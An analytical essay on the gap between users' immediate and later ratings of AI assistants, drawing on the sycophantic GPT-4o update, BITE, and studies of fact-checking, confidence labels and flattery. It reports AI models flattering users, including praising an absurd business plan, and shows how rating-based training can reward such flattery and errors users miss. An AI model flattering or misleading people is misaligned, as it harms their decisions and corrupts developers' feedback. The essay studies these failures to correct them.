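BITE's questionnaire covered whether an answer was helpful, accurate, relevant, trustworthy, clear and harmful. It didn't cover how participants felt, whether they regretted anything or how they expected to feel later, so the trial couldn't have detected mispredicted feelings even if every participant had them. The interviews contain good examples of people learning new facts, but these don't show that feelings played little part.

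An email is also a poor substitute for an outcome. BITE requested a second rating when a user opened a Gmail message that was on the same topic as an earlier conversation and used similar words. It measured similarity by dividing the number of distinct words the two texts shared by the number of distinct words in both combined, and the result had to be above 0.5. Suppose a conversation contains 400 distinct words and a hotel's confirmation email contains 100. Even if every word of the email also appears in the conversation, the score is 100/400, or 0.25, so BITE doesn't ask for a second rating.

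A short message with important news could therefore easily go unnoticed, while a long email that repeated the conversation could trigger a rating before anything had happened. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that an email doesn't show that the user acted on the advice or experienced its consequences. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and 44 hours may be too short even to get a grade back, while the designer would have given her second rating about eight months too early.

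### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is probably the best-known case in which immediate approval misled a company. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

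OpenAI relied partly on thumbs ratings to decide whether to release the model, as well as to train it. It gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. Those results were good, as were most of the company's automated test results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the user results and released the model.

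It is unclear how much of the damage came from using thumbs ratings in training. The same update changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI gave no results for a version trained without the ratings. The company also defended the ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user may give one because the answer is right, because she hasn't noticed that it is wrong, or because it flattered her.

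OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new models early. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't explain the new measures in detail, but said it paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly.

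Later releases had mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy. That October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests graded by language models, including one for emotional reliance on the assistant. On releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. Unlike thumbs ratings, these tests can catch flattery that users enjoy. But they don't collect later ratings from users, so they don't show whether the people who were flattered came to regret it.

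### Different judges, different conversations

In the GPT-4o episode, users who tested the model liked it, and OpenAI withdrew it days later after widespread criticism. This isn't clear evidence of a rating gap, because the people who complained weren't necessarily the people who had approved, and many were judging conversations that weren't their own. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) picked out a Reddit post by a user who said that ChatGPT had called his absurd business idea genius and advised him to put $30,000 into it. The poster and his readers could tell the advice was bad without waiting for the business to fail.

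Posts like that one could have changed other users' opinions by giving them new information. Suppose a woman has a plausible plan for a bakery, and ChatGPT tells her it is brilliant. She can't easily check this, so she gives the answer a thumbs-up. Then she reads that ChatGPT praised an absurd plan just as warmly. She still doesn't know whether her bakery would succeed, but she now knows that the praise was weak evidence that it would. If she lowers her rating, it is because she has corrected a belief about the answer, and she needn't have mispredicted any feelings.

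Another user might have enjoyed the compliments on Friday and been sick of them by Sunday without reading anything about the model. If he had expected to keep enjoying them, that would be affective misprediction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025). "Annoying" fits this user better than the woman with the bakery plan, but one executive's choice of words is weak evidence of how many users were like him.

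To tell these two kinds of user apart, OpenAI would have had to go back to people who gave the flattering model a thumbs-up, ask them to rate the same answers again, and find out what they had learned since.

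## Why each source needs a different remedy

A user who has grown tired of flattery needs different help from one who has learned that the praise was unfounded. The formula for the rating gap shows why:

R0 − R1 = (p − q)(f1 − f0) + q(f1 − s1) + (1 − q)(f0 − s0)

Here p is the probability users assign to an answer being right, and q is the share of answers that are right. Users predict that they will later rate a right answer f1 and a wrong one f0, and their actual later ratings are s1 and s0. A remedy for mispredicted feelings has to bring f1 and f0 closer to s1 and s0. A remedy for uncheckable answers has to move p toward 1 for right answers and toward 0 for wrong ones, not just bring the average p closer to q.

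### Remedies for mispredicted feelings

One remedy is to collect ratings after people have used an assistant many times, when they can report their feelings instead of predicting them. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, most of the warm chatbots' lead disappeared over time. But bored users may leave before anyone asks for their ratings.

Another remedy is to tell users how earlier users felt later. Suppose 100 people sent angry messages like the man's, and 60 of them later rated the draft 2 while 40 still gave it a 5. Their average is 3.2, which is a better forecast for the man than his own 5, even though he might be one of the 40. This works only if the earlier users resemble him and the satisfied ones reply as often as the unhappy ones.

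A developer can also subtract the initial appeal of warmth or flattery from immediate ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in two experiments that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, which would raise a 4.1 on a five-point scale to roughly 4.5.

But it is hard to know how much to subtract, because the appeal of jokes and friendliness faded in one trial, while the appeal of agreement lasted in another. Some agreement is also deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating than the others, and that the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. A blanket penalty on agreement would therefore also penalize an assistant for confirming a user's correct answer.

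### Finding out which answers are right

Developers can check answers to some tasks against a reference, such as the known solution to a maths problem. For tax advice, they need experts to label answers as right or wrong. Experts are expensive, so it matters how well other people can label the answers and which tools help them.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how well people could fact-check AI answers, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers that high-quality raters had already labelled. Online participants, who could search the web, judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% correctly, but did worse than people on the 280 sentences it was least confident about.

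The researchers then showed new participants different parts of the fact-checker's work on those 280 sentences. Without help, participants were right 71.3% of the time when the fact-checker's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Search results and quoted evidence raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second increase could be due to chance. Participants who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided participants when it was wrong.

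Evidence alone was the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy overall. That benefit disappeared once participants had more practice, and at that stage seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A checking tool that helps beginners may need to change as they improve.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives developers a reason for caution about replacing human raters with a language model. The researchers planted mistakes in good answers, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only inactive ones. A model then revised each answer, either with or without a comment explaining how to fix it.

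A large model fixed 95.6% of the mistakes with the comment and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. In a smaller test, even a comment saying only that the answer was wrong raised the share of mistakes fixed by 3.4 percentage points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one.

In some cases, only the revision made with the comment had fixed the mistake. A stronger model acting as judge preferred that revision in 54.6% of these cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. With feedback from real conversations, the figures were only 34% and 54%. These last two are less certain, because a human check only weakly matched the automated decisions about which revisions had solved the problem.

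User complaints can therefore contain information that a model judge misses, so developers shouldn't discard them. But a model that knew about the planted mistakes wrote the complaints about them, so the experiment shows how useful a correct complaint is but not how often users notice errors. Developers also need to sort complaints, because 47.9% of the feedback in the real conversations applied to everyone who might ask the same question, while the rest was personal, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

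### Whether users check

Sources can correct a user's belief only if she looks at them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Of the 199 people, 82 consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. They were not significantly more or less likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, so the users who most need links to sources may benefit least from them.

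Using other AI tools predicted more correct answers, but opening more ordinary websites didn't. This isn't strong evidence that a second chatbot is a good check, because the people who generally used more AI tools may have been better at this kind of task. They were more accurate overall, but no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI tools than usual.

Yazan and colleagues also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and enthusiastic phrases. When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version, although warmth had no significant effect on accuracy. If warmth makes people more trusting, it raises p as well as giving pleasure, so a discount for warmth would correct part of both errors.

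Many designers hope that a visible sign of reliability will help people who don't check answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several such signs with 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a blood-pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or nothing. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave the drug's usual starting dose as 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

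Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63 before the researchers told them whether the answer was correct. Once told, participants who had seen a confidence indicator rated their overall impression of the chatbot 0.43 points higher if the answer was right and 1.85 points lower if it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference.

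This is good evidence that people can care a lot about errors they barely noticed, although the second question reminded them of the verdict, which may have strengthened their reaction.

The result is weaker evidence against the indicators themselves, because the researchers showed both high- and low-confidence indicators with right and wrong answers alike. Users couldn't learn from them whether an answer was right. Even so, a high-confidence indicator raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points compared with a low-confidence one, about as much as a right answer did compared with a wrong one. Participants also saw the sources only in a screenshot and couldn't open them. Accurate indicators and sources that users can open might help more.

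Users can misunderstand even an accurate confidence percentage. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people thought it meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### Asking users only what they can judge

If users can't tell whether an answer is right, a developer can stop asking them to judge that and use experts or reference answers to check it instead. The rating form could still ask users whether the assistant answered the question, whether the reply was too long and whether the steps were clear.

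A developer who asks users "How accurate was this?" may partly be measuring the reply's length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 replies from 21 models that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among replies to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on average. People also saw longer replies as more factual, but the density of numbers and names had little to do with how factual a reply seemed. The researchers didn't check the facts, so the longer replies may really have been more informative.

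People's specific comments predicted their ratings better than their general priorities did. People who had asked for shorter replies in other conversations gave less credit for length when they rated a new conversation. Their rankings of broad qualities such as factuality and creativity didn't predict how much credit they gave for length.

A form should also let users say that they can't tell. Jain and colleagues gave their raters this option but asked them to avoid it, and counted it as a mistake. That makes sense for measuring accuracy, but "I can't tell" is one of the most useful replies for a developer who wants to know which answers users can check.

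The table compares these remedies with hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they rate.

| Remedy | What it changes | Mispredicted feelings | Uncheckable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings after repeated use | Replaces f1 and f0 with s1 and s0 | Helps | Helps only with errors users discover |
| Reports from earlier users | Moves f1 and f0 towards s1 and s0 | Helps if the users are similar | Can mislead if they missed the error |
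| Discount for warmth | Lowers R0 | Helps if the appeal fades | Helps only where warmth raised p |
| Reference answers and expert labels | Replace p with a verdict | No effect | Help |
| Sources and checking tools | Move p towards 1 or 0 | No effect | Help if people use them well |
| Random audit | Measures q | No effect | Shows how common errors are |
| Narrower rating form | Removes p from the rating | No effect | Helps if experts supply the verdict |
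| Simulated outcomes | Replace p with the simulator's belief | Help only if it predicts feelings | Help if it knows the facts |

### The cost of choosing the wrong remedy

Suppose a developer waits a month to collect more accurate ratings, and users discover a quarter of the wrong answers in that time. As in the worked example, they rate those answers 2.4 and all others 4.2. Wrong answers then average 3.75, only 0.45 points below right ones. The difference would have been 1.8 points if users had discovered every error, so waiting recovers only a quarter of it.

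Users also discover some errors more often than others, so waiting to collect ratings can do harm. If users discover 80% of the fixes that leave a laptop broken but only 5% of the unnecessary new motherboards, the later ratings average 2.76 for the failed fixes and 4.11 for the motherboards. Training an assistant on these ratings would favor recommending a new motherboard whenever it was unsure.

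Reports from earlier users have the same weakness. If the tax office has caught only one designer in ten, the advice still has an average rating of 4.7 after eight months, and the next designer who sees that rating will trust the wrong answer even more.

The opposite mistake is to fact-check the angry message. The man already knows it is accurate, so confirming the dates might only make him more confident about sending it.

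Simulated outcomes can correct false beliefs only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. The assistant's claims can't change the simulated outcome, but training can still reward an error that the assistant and the simulator share. If one model plays both the tax adviser and the tax office, and wrongly treats the suit as deductible in both roles, the simulated office will accept the claim. The simulated shop avoided this problem because the researchers had a complete table of product features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations.

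### Whose judgement should count

Correcting a fact is easy to justify because it serves what the user wanted both earlier and later. The designer wanted a valid deduction when she bought the suit, and she still wanted one when the tax office wrote to her. If the assistant had told her the truth, nobody would have had to choose between her earlier and later judgements.

A developer needs a reason to prefer the man's later rating of 2 to his earlier rating of 5. Sometimes a user's original aim provides one. This man sent the message to feel relieved but felt ashamed instead, so it failed by the standard he had when he sent it.

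But suppose he had sent the message because he thought his friend deserved to hear the truth, however bad he felt afterward. A month later, he cares more about the friendship and wishes he had kept quiet. He has changed his mind about what matters, and his later view isn't necessarily better, but he didn't mispredict anything that mattered to him when he sent the message.

There are good reasons to listen to the later self, who has more experience and has to live with the consequences for longer. But these reasons aren't conclusive, because people also come to accept things they can't change, and they judge decisions by outcomes that depended on luck. A later feeling also doesn't always matter more than an earlier one. Someone who asks for a ghost story at midnight may love it and rate it 5, then rate it 2 when she is tired the next morning. If the developer trained only on morning ratings,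 she would get duller stories.

This gives developers a reason to prefer remedies that inform users over ones that overrule them. Telling the man that 60 of 100 people regretted a similar message improves his forecast and leaves the decision to him. Training the assistant to refuse such messages because people regret them replaces his own judgement with the later one, so the developer should have a stronger justification for it.

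### People who prefer comfort

Some people knowingly prefer comfort to accuracy. A woman who shows an assistant her late father's poems may want to hear that they are lovely rather than where the metre fails. Correcting every generous remark would not help her, either at the time or later.

Some evidence suggests that many people like sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

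People can choose to give up accuracy only if they know what they are giving up. These participants compared three styles of conversation, but they didn't learn whether the agreeable chatbot had told them anything false. Their choice shows that they enjoyed talking to it, but they may still want to know about a serious error.

Other evidence suggests that demand for flattery has limits. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who didn't know which version they were using liked a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the standard one. They may have liked the amount of flattery in the standard version. Naveed and Fain note that truthfulness is among the qualities people most often say they want from AI, but warn that people may prefer something different in use.

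The formula allows for someone who doesn't mind errors. If she would rate a right and a wrong answer the same, f1 − f0 is zero, and so is her correctness part, however overconfident she is. A reveal would not change her rating. The people in the study by Warren and colleagues clearly did mind errors, but they were judging advice about plants, physics and medicine, so the finding may not apply to a father's poems.

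An assistant can also usually comfort someone without saying anything false. It can speak warmly about the poems without claiming that a publisher would accept them. And a comforting answer that falsely accuses a friend harms the friend as well as the user.

### Audit first, then choose

When a developer doesn't know what causes the rating gap, checking the facts should come first, because undiscovered errors can pass for mispredicted feelings.

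Experts who haven't seen the ratings should judge a random sample of the rated answers, including those nobody complained about. If the sample has 400 answers and 60% are right, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If 98% are right, the sample will contain only about eight errors, so the developer will need to add doubtful answers.

The quality of the auditors matters as much as the size of the sample. Suppose they misjudge a quarter of both the right and the wrong answers, which is about the overall error rate of the unaided participants in the first experiment by Jain and colleagues. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will then appear to be right only 70% of the time:

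0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

To reduce this error, the developer can have several people check each answer and test them on answers whose correctness is already known.

The next step is to compare how users rated the right and wrong answers. For example, an audit of a tax assistant might find 100 errors in 400 answers, with users rating the wrong answers 4.2 on average and the right ones 4.3. Telling a random half of these users which answers were wrong would show whether they care about the errors. If their ratings of the wrong answers then drop sharply, the developer should train on expert labels, show users the evidence and stop treating a thumbs-up as a sign of accuracy.

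An assistant for personal messages might make only 12 false statements in 400 drafts, yet see its ratings fall by a full point within a month. So few errors can't explain a drop that large. The developer should ask users what changed and, if they mispredicted their feelings, show future users how earlier ones felt. If an assistant has both problems, correcting the facts first will make later ratings a clearer measure of users' feelings.

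Even experts won't be able to check some claims, such as those about why a friend cancelled three times. The auditors should record these separately instead of guessing whether they are true, and the developer can train the assistant to say that it has heard only one side of the story.

The developer should repeat the audit with a fresh sample after each major update. An assistant that has learned to avoid the errors experts catch may still make the ones they miss, so some of the new auditors should be people who didn't label the training data.
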